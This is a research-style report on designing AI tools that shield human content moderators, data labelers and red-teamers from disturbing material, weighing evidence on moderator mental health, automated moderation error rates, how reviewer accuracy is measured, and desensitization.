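# Designing AI assistance that shields human reviewers from harmful material without degrading their judgment

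## Who reviews harmful material and what a protective interface changes

Content review means judging whether material breaks a rule or poses a danger. Much of what reviewers see is harmless, but some of it is violent, sexual, hateful or otherwise disturbing, and looking at it for a living leaves some of them with lasting psychological harm. Software can reduce that exposure by blurring a photograph, replacing a slur with a milder word, showing a short description instead of a video, or keeping an item from reaching a person at all. Shielding is any such change to what a reviewer sees, made to reduce distress. The original is the item as someone posted it or an AI system generated it.

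The trouble is that reviewers judge from what they see, so anything that software hides to spare them may be something they needed.

### The people who do the work

Social media moderators are the largest and best-known group. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, says the material included pornography, "a lot of terrorist organisations", child sexual exploitation, self-harm, accidents and cruelty to animals. Many moderators work for outside contractors.

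Data labelers do related work for AI companies, sorting and grading the examples from which models learn, including examples of what a model should refuse to produce. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 such workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Median pay was $15 an hour, and 23 percent had health insurance from their employer. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

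Red-teamers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output, usually before release, so that the developer can fix the weakness. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from content moderation because red-teamers help create the material. Someone testing for racist output may have to adopt the viewpoint and coded language of a white supremacist, record what the model produced and how harmful it could be, then start again.

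AI companies also employ people to read users' conversations with chatbots. Leaked documents obtained for *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) show people reading real ChatGPT prompts to improve the product, and *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts their number in the hundreds. Other reviewers look for danger. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group working through millions of messages and unable to keep up with the disturbing ones. A former member said the work had felt like reading people's diaries for a living.

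Finally, police officers and hotline analysts review harmful material when they investigate child sexual abuse. Their task differs from a moderator's in a way that matters for design, because an investigator who is trying to find the child can't stop at the first clear violation as a moderator can. The investigator has to keep looking, often at the background of the picture, for anything that reveals a place or a date.

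### How much machines now decide

On the big platforms, software makes most removal decisions. Elton reports that TikTok took down more than 188 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 percent of them through automated detection. For the European Union, where large platforms must publish such figures by law, the trade news site Social Media Today reports about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. TikTok then had 3,738 moderators covering the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The other 5.9 percent still amounts to about six million removals in half a year, not counting the material that moderators reviewed and decided to keep.

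Meta (2026) likewise announced in March that more advanced AI would take over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content" over the next few years, while people would keep the hardest and most consequential decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarizing Financial Times reporting, large language models already handle roughly half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and Meta plans to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. In Meta's tests, these models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations.

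A much lower figure comes from the European Commission's database of platforms' moderation decisions, which lists 43 percent of the 3.8 billion entries from a recent six-month period as fully automated. But the database also covers unsafe products and breaches of consumer law, so it is a poor guide to how platforms handle violence or abuse.

People still have to review harmful material partly because platforms make so many moderation decisions that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. If the same rate held for the removals of early 2026, the other 2.4 percent would amount to more than two million mistakes in six months. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 8.8 million of the 184 million videos it removed in the first quarter of 2026, according to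 Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026).

The mistakes also seem to be concentrated in ambiguous and non-English posts. Meta employees told The Guardian in November 2026 that the automated tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and take down legitimate posts, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). They also described "skeleton teams", though accounts of the cuts differ. That article reports that some groups lost half or two-thirds of their staff, while Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that they kept half or two-thirds. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the prospect of sparing people the worst material. Yet Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s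 Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, also warned that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humor and coded language. These reports don't contradict Meta's 13 percent figure, which is an average, because a system can beat people on average while doing worse on the ambiguous minority.

Meta's models also learned from earlier decisions by human reviewers, and people will presumably have to make new ones as slang and rules change. If automation keeps taking the obvious cases first, the remaining reviewers will see fewer items, and a larger share of those will depend on a small detail. Careless shielding will then do more harm than it did when most of the queue was easy.

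### One video, from upload to appeal

*Cleaning Up in the Attention Economy*, by the British research agency Revealing Reality, gives the clearest public description of the route an item takes through moderation. It draws on interviews in 2022 with five moderators at one video-sharing platform. The sample is small, and software does more of the work now, but the stages are much the same. One of the moderators, under the pseudonym Christian, came across footage of a murder. A user who had not filmed it had reposted it with a banner showing his username on another platform.

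A video like that first went through detection software, which scanned uploads and removed whatever plainly broke the rules. Unclear cases went into a queue, and other queues held videos that users had reported or that had passed a certain number of views. First-round moderators saw only still images from the video. Second-round moderators, including Christian, watched it in full, with sound, and decided whether to flag it for removal, limit who could see it, pass it to another team or leave it up. A quality team rechecked about a tenth of their decisions.

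Each second-round moderator had to review 1,300 to 1,700 videos a day, which left roughly 15 to 20 seconds for each. Nicolas, another of the five, coped by playing up to four videos at once, at four times normal speed.

The last stage is appeal, when the user objects and someone reviews the decision again. In the EU, the user can also take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People appeal when they think they have a case, so the figure does not represent moderation decisions in general. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, complains that in the vast majority of account suspensions, platforms are unable or unwilling to hand over the disputed content. Without that content, the centre cannot review the decision independently.

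Flagged chatbot conversations follow a similar path, but reviewers face a more serious decision. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI detected the account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that its criteria for referral are flexible because a user may never state the target, means or timing of an attack. In such cases, reviewers have to look for indirect signs.

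### Where shielding can act

Software can protect the reviewer at four points on this route. The first is triage of the queue, where automatic sorting determines which items a person sees, in what order and with what label. The other three change the display. Software can alter the image, as Facebook's blur and greyscale settings do. It can also replace offensive words with milder ones while trying to keep the meaning, which is called text softening. Or it can show an AI summary, a model's shorter account of a conversation, picture or video, before the original or instead of it. Designers often add a reveal control, such as a hover, click or slider, that brings back part or all of the original.

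The still images at Christian's platform give a rough idea of what reviewers can miss when they see a reduced display, although nothing suggests that the platform used the stills to protect anyone. The murder video had got past the still-image stage. So had the video that Janine, a third interviewee, said had scarred her most, in which two children play with a nail gun. "You don't see the nail getting shot", she said, "but you can hear it." Stills from that video might well have shown only children with a power tool.

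### The details that distress and the details that decide

In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) framed the design problem as finding how little of an objectionable image a reviewer can see and still identify it correctly. They planned an experiment in which people would say what kind of content each image showed and, separately, whether they would approve it for Facebook. A blurred image may well be enough to identify the kind of content, but deciding whether to approve it is much harder.

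Suppose a clip shows a gunman killing a man in the street. A news organization posts it with a reporter's voice giving the place and date. An admirer of the gunman posts the same clip with triumphant music and a caption that praises the killing. Platforms commonly allow the news report, perhaps behind a warning, and ban the admirer's post. With a heavy blur and the sound off, the two videos look identical. A summary such as "footage of a street shooting" describes both accurately, and software that softens the caption may well remove the words that praise the killing.

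In this example, a designer could blur the body and leave the caption, banner and soundtrack unaltered, because much of the evidence is away from the wound. In other cases, the decision depends on some of the worst things in the clip. The reviewer may have to know whether it replays the moment of death in slow motion, whether the person on the ground is still alive, or whether the people filming are laughing.

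### Measuring judgment

To find out whether shielding damages judgment, researchers need items whose correct answer is already settled. They count the violations that the reviewer missed and the false removals, which are harmless items that the reviewer took down. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of violating items that the reviewer caught. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer called violations.

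Two further measures come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

and threshold is

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell violations from harmless items, and higher values mean better discrimination. A positive c means an item has to seem quite severe before the reviewer calls it a violation, while a negative c means the reviewer calls items violations readily.

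Some invented numbers show why both are necessary. Say that 100 of 1,000 items break the rules.

| What the reviewer sees | Violations caught (of 100) | False removals (of 900) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 90 | 90 | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Blurred items, and the reviewer becomes reluctant to remove | 70 | 19 | 95% | 2.56 | 0.75 |
| Blurred items, and the reviewer can no longer tell them apart | 70 | 270 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

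Recall falls from 90 to 70 percent with either kind of blurring. The reluctant reviewer can still tell the items apart as well as before but needs stronger evidence to flag one, which new instructions might correct. Instructions cannot restore the information lost by a reviewer who can no longer tell the items apart. Accuracy alone would be misleading here, because it rises for the reluctant reviewer even though 20 more violations get through. TikTok's 97.6 percent figure calls for the same caution, since it covers only the decisions its software made and not the violations the software never flagged.

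Time per item also matters. If a blurred video takes three extra seconds to open, opening 1,500 of them adds 75 minutes to a shift, and a reviewer with a quota may stop opening them.

### Measuring wellbeing

Researchers measure mood mostly with short questionnaires. In the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), people rate how strongly they feel each emotion on a list, which gives separate scores for positive and negative feeling. In the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience (SPANE), they rate how often they had feelings such as good, bad, pleasant or unpleasant. Dang and colleagues used SPANE, with a five-point scale, to measure how participants had felt during the moderation task they had just finished, and a short form of PANAS, with a seven-point scale, to measure how they felt at that moment.

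Neither scale measures later effects such as intrusions, which are unwanted, involuntary memories of material seen earlier. Researchers count intrusions by asking people to record each one, often in a diary over several days. Pendse and colleagues list intrusive thoughts among the harms that both moderators and red-teamers report. Janine told Revealing Reality that she could still play one video through in her head from start to finish. Her mood at the end of that shift would not have predicted this, and an interface that improves PANAS scores after an hour's work may or may not reduce the number of intrusions.

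## What the evidence shows about harm to reviewers

Surveys of reviewers regularly find more distress than in the general population, and psychiatrists have treated some reviewers for disorders that stopped them working. It is far less clear how much of this distress comes from the material itself. This matters for shielding because blurring a picture can relieve only the distress the picture causes, not any distress caused by quotas or low wages.

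### How watching can make people ill

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves intrusive memories of a traumatic event, avoidance of reminders, more negative moods and beliefs, and a body that stays on alert. To diagnose it, a clinician must establish that the patient experienced a qualifying event. Under the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, published in 2013, "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of other people's trauma can qualify. One of the manual's examples is a police officer who repeatedly encounters details of child abuse.

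Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) point out in *I've Seen Enough* that exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures does not count "unless this exposure is work related". A moderator who watches execution videos for work can therefore meet the criterion, though someone who watches the same videos privately does not. The moderator must still have the symptoms to receive the diagnosis.

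Gauthier and colleagues explain the process through fear learning. When someone survives an attack, the brain links the danger to whatever else was present, such as a smell or a tone of voice, and those cues can later set off memories and alarm on their own. People also learn fear by seeing others get hurt. Someone who sees television footage of a bad crash at a junction may start avoiding that junction, which is useful if it is dangerous. Learning fear by watching others involves the amygdala, a brain region central to fear, as does learning it from direct danger.

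Watching harmful material is generally less likely to cause lasting illness than being in direct danger, and only about 4 percent of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD. But these findings come from people with ordinary lives, while a reviewer may judge hundreds or thousands of items in a day.

Other kinds of harm are less closely tied to the images. Secondary traumatic stress refers to PTSD-like symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering, whether or not they meet the full criteria for PTSD. Depression can follow months of grim material, but it can also follow job strain, which means high demands with little control over the work. Burnout is exhaustion and hopelessness from constant demands, so even a reviewer who only sees spam could develop it.

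### A survey of one company's moderators

The best prevalence figures come from *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025), a survey of moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. Of the company's roughly 200 moderators, 160 responded (80 percent), so the results probably describe that workforce well. More than three-quarters encountered hate speech, and about a third encountered child sexual abuse material.

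The main questionnaire was the CORE-10, which has ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself over the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. In this group, 24.4 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 33.75 percent scored 13 or more, the level that the researchers associate with clinical depression. The average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general-population sample of 535 adults. The difference looks smaller when the group is compared with students, 17.2 percent of whom scored in the moderate-to-severe range in another study.

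Spence and DeMarco designed the survey to check an earlier one by Spence and colleagues, which had found higher rates in an anonymous online sample.

| | Earlier online survey | Spence and DeMarco |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Anyone who said they were a moderator | 160 of about 200 at one company |
| Average age | 34 | 30 |
| Average time in the job | 52 months | 21 months |
| Largest regional group | Europe, 45.1% | Asia, 62.5% |
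| Moderate-to-severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score of 13 or more | 47.6% | 33.75% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Nobody knows how many people saw the link to the online survey and ignored it. Moderators whom the work had traumatized may have been more eager to answer, and some respondents may never have been moderators. That could explain why distress was ten points more common among the online respondents. But they had also been in the job more than twice as long, and if harm builds up over the years, the higher figure could be accurate for people with that much experience. The comparison can't separate these explanations. A fair estimate is that between a quarter and a third of moderators in samples like these have substantial distress.

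### Daily exposure and the step in the data

Spence and DeMarco also asked how often the moderators encountered content they found distressing. Forty-six said daily, 43 said weekly or monthly, and 71 said less often or never. The researchers then compared distress across these levels of exposure, adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job.

Moderators with daily exposure scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those with weekly or monthly exposure, and 4.7 points higher than those with rarer exposure. On a secondary trauma scale from 17 to 85, the gaps were 8.7 and 8.9 points. All four gaps are large, at more than half a standard deviation each. By subtraction, moderators with weekly or monthly exposure differed from those with rarer exposure by only about 0.2 points on either scale.

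Distress was about the same up to weekly exposure and much higher at daily exposure. The earlier survey also found more distress with daily exposure than with exposure less than once a month, so the daily result is less likely to be due to chance. How distress changes between rare and daily exposure is less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between daily and weekly-or-monthly exposure on the CORE-10 runs from 0.6 to 8.4 points, and with so few people in the middle group, a moderate difference between weekly and rarer exposure could easily have gone unnoticed.

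A deeper problem is that the question was about content the moderators *found* distressing, so the answers mix what appeared on the screen with how each person reacted to it. A moderator who is already depressed may be upset by a clip that doesn't bother a colleague, and would then report more frequent exposure from the same queue. Some of the step could therefore come from distress increasing reported exposure, rather than the reverse.

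Even among the 46 moderators with daily exposure, 16 (about 35 percent) scored in the healthy or low range of the CORE-10, compared with about 66 percent of everyone else.

### When clinicians interview the moderators

Screening questionnaires usually flag more people than a clinician would diagnose. In a Microsoft-funded study, Gauthier and colleagues used both a questionnaire and diagnostic interviews. They recruited 19 content moderators in the Seattle area and, for comparison, 26 data labelers and technology support workers who did not expect to see distressing material. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the cut-off on a PTSD questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one of them.

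This is a reason for caution about the same team's larger survey, of 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On questionnaires, 25.9 percent scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48.5 percent above the cut-off for depression. The moderators reported an average of 13 work-related intrusions in the previous two weeks. Nobody interviewed them, so the true rate of PTSD could be well below a quarter, but 19 Americans are too few to estimate how far below.

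The Seattle interviews found more depression than PTSD. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, and none of the 26 comparison workers did. All three cases would fall among the moderators by chance about 7 percent of the time, so this is suggestive at best. Interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe, at 5.6 against 0.04 on a scale that goes up to 80. Much of that gap comes from the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All the moderators had one through their work, but only one comparison worker did, so the other 25 automatically scored zero.

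Rates are much higher in a survey of 134 moderators from 12 African countries, published at a computing conference in 2026. According to Think Global Health's *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet*, more than half had moderate to severe distress, as did about 78 percent of those who had worked on Meta's platforms. Former moderators were worse off than current ones. Academics designed the survey with current and former moderators, and the team included activists. This may have helped them reach people who would not trust an employer's questionnaire, but it may also have attracted people with a grievance.

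### Following moderators through their first year

All of these surveys covered a single point in time, except for a three-month follow-up in Seattle. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) took longer, tracking 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, who had access to its resilience program during paid time. Coaches and licensed mental health professionals ran sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system, and attendance was 80 to 90 percent. All the researchers worked for TaskUs, though not for the team that delivered the program.

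The researchers grouped the survey answers by time in the job. The first set came from moderators in their first three months, the second from those in months 5 to 10, and the last from those in months 11 to 16. The "18 months" in the paper is the period over which TaskUs ran the surveys. At the last measurement, the moderators had been in the job for an average of 13.6 months.

Average secondary traumatic stress scores barely changed across the three measurements, at 21.1, 21.5 and 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, all in the low range. Between the first and last measurements, burnout, also scored from 10 to 50, rose by 1.2 points, and satisfaction from helping others fell by 1.6. Resilience, scored from 0 to 40, fell by 0.9. These last three changes were statistically significant but small. Savio and colleagues interpret the stable stress scores as a sign that the program may protect moderators.

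The study can't support that conclusion, because it had no control group. Savio and colleagues argue that withholding support from people in a risky job would be unethical, so they compare their results with earlier research on moderators. But those earlier moderators worked elsewhere and mostly filled in different questionnaires. TaskUs also screens applicants with a psychological test meant partly to predict who would cope badly, so its moderators may have done better than average even without the program.

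The other difficulty is dropout, because only 131 of the 311 moderators had a third measurement. The other 180 had left, had started too late or had chosen not to answer, and the researchers don't know which. At the first measurement, moderators who later had no third score averaged about 21.8 for secondary traumatic stress, against 20.2 for those who did. At the second, the averages were about 22.3 and 20.4 (calculated from the published averages). The missing moderators were therefore a little worse off from the start, and the gap is bigger than any change in secondary traumatic stress that the study recorded over time. If the most distressed people tended to leave, the average among those who stayed would look stable even while the job was harming some of them. Emotional numbing could also keep the scores flat.

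The study makes a steep, general decline in the first year unlikely among screened and supported moderators. A few people could still become seriously ill even if the average holds steady.

### Patients and claimants

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who came to a psychiatric clinic at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona after five years as a moderator. Her work had included images of sexual assault and pedophilia. For a year she had had daily panic attacks, insomnia, vivid nightmares and intrusive images of what she had seen. She was intensely afraid for her son's safety and also avoided contact with him. Psychological treatment and the antidepressant sertraline helped somewhat, but most of her symptoms persisted.

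A single case can't show how common such an illness is, but it does show that symptoms can closely match the material a reviewer has seen. Working conditions alone can't easily explain this, because poor pay can make a person anxious or depressed but would not give her intrusive images of abuse she had reviewed.

The largest set of clinical diagnoses comes from a lawsuit in Kenya. Former Facebook moderators are suing Meta and the contractor Samasource, now called Sama, which ran a moderation hub in Nairobi. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for a psychological assessment. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, classed 81 percent of those assessed as having severe PTSD. The claimants' lawyers filed his reports with the court on 4 December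 2024.

Eighty-one percent of 144 is about 117 people. Even if the other 41 claimants were all well, the rate for the whole group would be 63 percent, so volunteering for the assessment can't account for the high rate. Joining the lawsuit might, because people whom the work had harmed had more reason to sue. The claimants also stood to gain from a diagnosis, and the reports were evidence for their side. The diagnoses may still be correct, but the 81 percent figure describes these claimants and should not be applied to moderators in general.

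The timing also makes it harder to tell what caused the harm. In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Kanyanya said that many moderators were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they had stopped moderating. That could mean the injuries last. But according to the campaign group Foxglove, which supports the case, the contractor laid off all 260 moderators at the hub in 2023, so many of the people Kanyanya examined had also lost their jobs.

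The court has not yet decided whether the work caused the illnesses. It postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). On 22 April it ordered a Meta director and several people who had given statements for Sama to appear for cross-examination, with the hearing date still to come, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). In mid-November, Ngugi (2026) wrote in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the central legal question, whether Meta owes these workers anything when it never formally employed them, was still open. Meta denies that it was their employer, and both companies say that professionals at the workplace looked after the moderators' mental health.

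Thirty more former workers sued Meta and Sama in Kenya in 2026, over work that included labeling sexual and violent footage to train AI. According to Catalan News' *Hundreds of Facebook moderators in Barcelona file complaints* (2025), 344 moderators in Barcelona filed complaints for severe mental injuries and asked for up to €100,000 each. Meta paid $52 million in 2020 to settle with American moderators (Context, *'Bosses see us as machines'*). A settlement doesn't establish whether the work caused the illness, but Spence and DeMarco cite one case in which a Spanish court ruled that a moderator's mental illness came from the work.

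### How much of the harm comes from the content

No published study has measured moderators' mental health before their first day of work and then followed them for years alongside similar people in other jobs. Several explanations other than the work itself therefore remain possible for any mental health problems found in moderators.

People who become moderators may have been more vulnerable before they took the job. In Seattle, 11 of the 19 moderators had had major depression at some point in their lives, against 7 of the 26 comparison workers, but Gauthier and colleagues can't say how many of those episodes came before the job. Selection can also hide harm. Employers screen out applicants who seem likely to cope badly, and surveys of current staff may miss the people who suffer most because they have quit. The worse scores among former moderators in Africa fit that pattern, although unemployment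 could also explain them.

Working conditions are a harder problem, because at many companies the people who see the worst material also have the worst jobs. The 15 to 20 seconds per video that moderators described to Revealing Reality would be stressful whatever the videos showed. The Kenyan claimants say they earned about $2.20 an hour while moderators in other countries earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One said nobody had warned him about the content before he started. On his first day he watched militants make five men dig their own graves and then kill them with machetes. He stayed because he did not want to lose the job. In a case like his, the effects of the content and of having no alternative are hard to separate even in principle.

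Secrecy may itself harm moderators. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) describes confidentiality agreements that threaten harsh penalties for workers who speak out. The 30 workers in the newer Kenyan case say their agreements bound them even after they left. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators abroad. Those who had told fewer people about their work had more severe depression and, among those with a qualifying trauma, more severe PTSD symptoms. Secrecy may have cut them off from support, or people who feel worse may talk less. Similarly, Spence and DeMarco found markedly higher distress among moderators who worried that the company's wellbeing service was not confidential.

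Reviewers also fear losing their jobs, often with good reason. A contractor in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people in 2025 when its contract with Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A minority union calls the layoffs retaliation and is asking a court to cancel them. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after it also lost a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

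One result from Spence and DeMarco shows how much the rest of the job can matter. Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved, even though they now looked at hate speech and abuse. The company's wellbeing service, which was tailored to moderators, may be part of the reason, and customer support is also stressful in its own way.

Gauthier and colleagues go further and argue that organizational conditions often shape the risk more than the amount of exposure does. In their data, the number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content did not predict PTSD or depression, while a poorer workplace culture was associated with more depression. But most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such content, and the most common answers were two hours abroad and three in Seattle. Hardly any had long exposure, so the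 study provides little evidence about its effects on people like the former moderator in the Kenyan case who said in The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* that the job had meant looking at horrors for eight hours a day.

The content probably does some harm. There is a plausible mechanism, two surveys found more distress among people exposed daily, and reviewers' intrusive thoughts are of the material itself. Nobody has established how much of the distress in the surveys would disappear if reviewers stopped seeing the content.

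### What less exposure could achieve

The survey by Spence and DeMarco gives a rough upper estimate of how much reducing exposure could help at one company. On the generous assumption that exposure frequency caused the whole gap between daily and weekly-or-monthly exposure, a moderator who went from daily to weekly exposure would score about 4.5 points lower on the CORE-10, a worthwhile improvement for that person. If the company did this for everyone with daily exposure (28.7 percent of its moderators), the workforce average would fall by about 1.3 points, from 10.7 to 9.4, which is still twice the general-population average of 4.7.

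The real effect is probably smaller, since some of the gap may reflect working conditions or people who were already distressed. Even so, the best-supported reduction is from daily to weekly exposure. People who already see distressing material only once a week might benefit from seeing it less often, but there is no comparable evidence for this, and the survey found almost no difference between them and people with rarer exposure.

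How a company reduces exposure from daily to weekly also matters. It could send fewer distressing items to human moderators, or spread the items across more moderators so that no one sees them every day. Spreading them out protects some moderators by exposing others, which could be worthwhile if harm does rise sharply with daily exposure. Saving a week's items for one day is riskier. Spence and DeMarco asked how often moderators saw distressing content, not how many items they saw, so their results can't show whether fifty videos on a Monday are better than ten each weekday.

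With blurring, a moderator may still see a murder every day, but in less detail. Whether that counts as less exposure depends on whether the blurred version still distresses them, which the survey can't show. When Stockwell asked Meta about the Kenyan diagnoses, the company pointed to its blur and greyscale settings. But nobody has published figures on how many of the Nairobi moderators used those settings, so the diagnoses are not evidence that blurring fails.

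Employers could also cancel out the benefit. If a manager decides that blurred items are easier and raises the daily quota, reviewers see less gore per item but more items, under greater time pressure. To find out whether shielding helped, a company would have to measure harm to its reviewers before and after the change, while keeping quotas, pay and breaks the same.

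## How repeated exposure changes a reviewer's judgment

A moderator who has watched a thousand beatings may judge the next one differently from a newcomer. If repeated exposure makes reviewers miss violations, shielding could improve their accuracy as well as their wellbeing. But reviewers learn what severe material looks like by seeing it, so someone who sees only blurred material could become worse at recognizing it. The evidence for either effect is thin, and it is hard to interpret because researchers use the word "desensitization" for several different changes.

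### Feeling less, rating lower and deciding differently

In the narrow sense, desensitization is a weaker emotional reaction after repeated exposure. For example, a threat that once made a reviewer's heart race no longer does. The reviewer may also start to rate threats as less severe, giving a 3 out of 5 to one they would once have rated a 5, or may start to leave up threats they would once have removed.

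Any of these can happen without the others. An emergency doctor can stop feeling sick at the sight of blood and still recognize a dangerous wound. A moderator can feel nothing about a slur and still remove it because the rules list the word. A moderator's decisions can also change while their feelings stay the same, for instance after a manager criticizes them for removing too much.

Researchers can measure how upsetting people find harmful content separately from how severe they judge it to be. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about different kinds of harmful post. For each kind, participants said how upsetting it was, how large a fine the poster should pay, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The first question is about feeling,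 and the other two are about severity.

People who find a post hateful do not always want it removed. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025), 2,622 Germans and Americans took the role of a moderator. About 60 percent rated "Women should be punched in the face" as very or extremely hateful, but no more than 52 percent wanted the platform to delete it.

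### Whether numbness protects reviewers

Some reviewers need a degree of numbness to do the job. Pendse and colleagues, drawing on research with moderators by Roberts, Steiger and Spence, describe this numbness as adaptive. Someone who reacts strongly to every item will struggle to finish a shift. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a worker who had labeled hate speech said they had to walk away from the computer about every 30 minutes, which they did not do with other tasks.

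Numbness might even make decisions more consistent. Another worker in that study said that on days when they hated "how sensitive the whole world is", they might choose "non-hate speech". A reviewer with weaker feelings about the material may find it easier to apply the written rule the same way every day. But numbness can also trouble reviewers themselves. Pendse and colleagues cite moderators who felt that being able to do the work meant something was wrong with them.

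Numbness can impair reviewers' judgment because they rely partly on their own emotional reactions to decide whether a post is threatening, degrading or gratuitously violent, as platform rules often require. It hardly matters for an explicit death threat, where the words are enough, but a reviewer who no longer feels any menace in "I know which bus your daughter takes" may mistake that veiled threat for an ordinary remark.

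Long experience doesn't numb every reviewer. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had 387 people, nearly all with moderation experience, judge hundreds of posts in about 45 minutes. Those who had moderated for more than two years reported more stress during the task than those with less experience (2.54 versus 2.30 on a five-point scale). They were also more distressed, particularly if their breaks included pictures of baby animals or landscapes, which the researchers had expected to help. The experienced moderators may have been more stressed people to begin with, and most of those still moderating did so part-time. Still, the result doesn't fit easily with any theory that reviewers steadily feel less.

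### Experiments on hate speech

*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) is the best-known evidence that exposure changes judgment. It combined two national surveys in Poland with a laboratory experiment. Among the 1,007 adults surveyed, those who encountered hate speech more often found it less offensive and were more prejudiced against the groups it targeted. The survey of 682 adolescents found the same pattern. Neither survey can show whether the exposure or the attitudes came first, since prejudiced people may spend more time where hate speech is common and may have found it harmless all along.

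The experiment addressed that problem by controlling what people read. Seventy-six students looked through five pages from discussion forums. Their task, according to International Business Times, was to assess the look and readability of the page design. Half saw pages with hateful comments, and those students then found hate speech less offensive. They were also less willing to accept members of minority groups in their close surroundings, according to *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a summary from the International Society for Research on Aggression.

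This is decent evidence that brief exposure can lower severity ratings, but it has limits. With about 38 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. Soral and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean how offensive people find hate speech, which is a severity rating and not d′. The students didn't decide whether to remove anything, and they came across the comments while thinking about page design, whereas a moderator reads a comment to decide whether it is unacceptable.

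In the study by Munzert and colleagues, each participant judged eight invented posts. Participants rated the second to eighth posts as less offensive and less hateful than the first, as desensitization would predict, but chose to delete them more often. The effects were small, less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The lower ratings may not reflect desensitization at all, because participants had nothing to compare the first post with.

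Munzert and colleagues also randomized whether people answered questions about free speech before or after judging the posts. Those who judged the posts first were about 8 percentage points less likely to agree that people should be able to express unpopular opinions that others find deeply offensive. Judging posts seems to make people stricter about offensive speech, at least in the short run.

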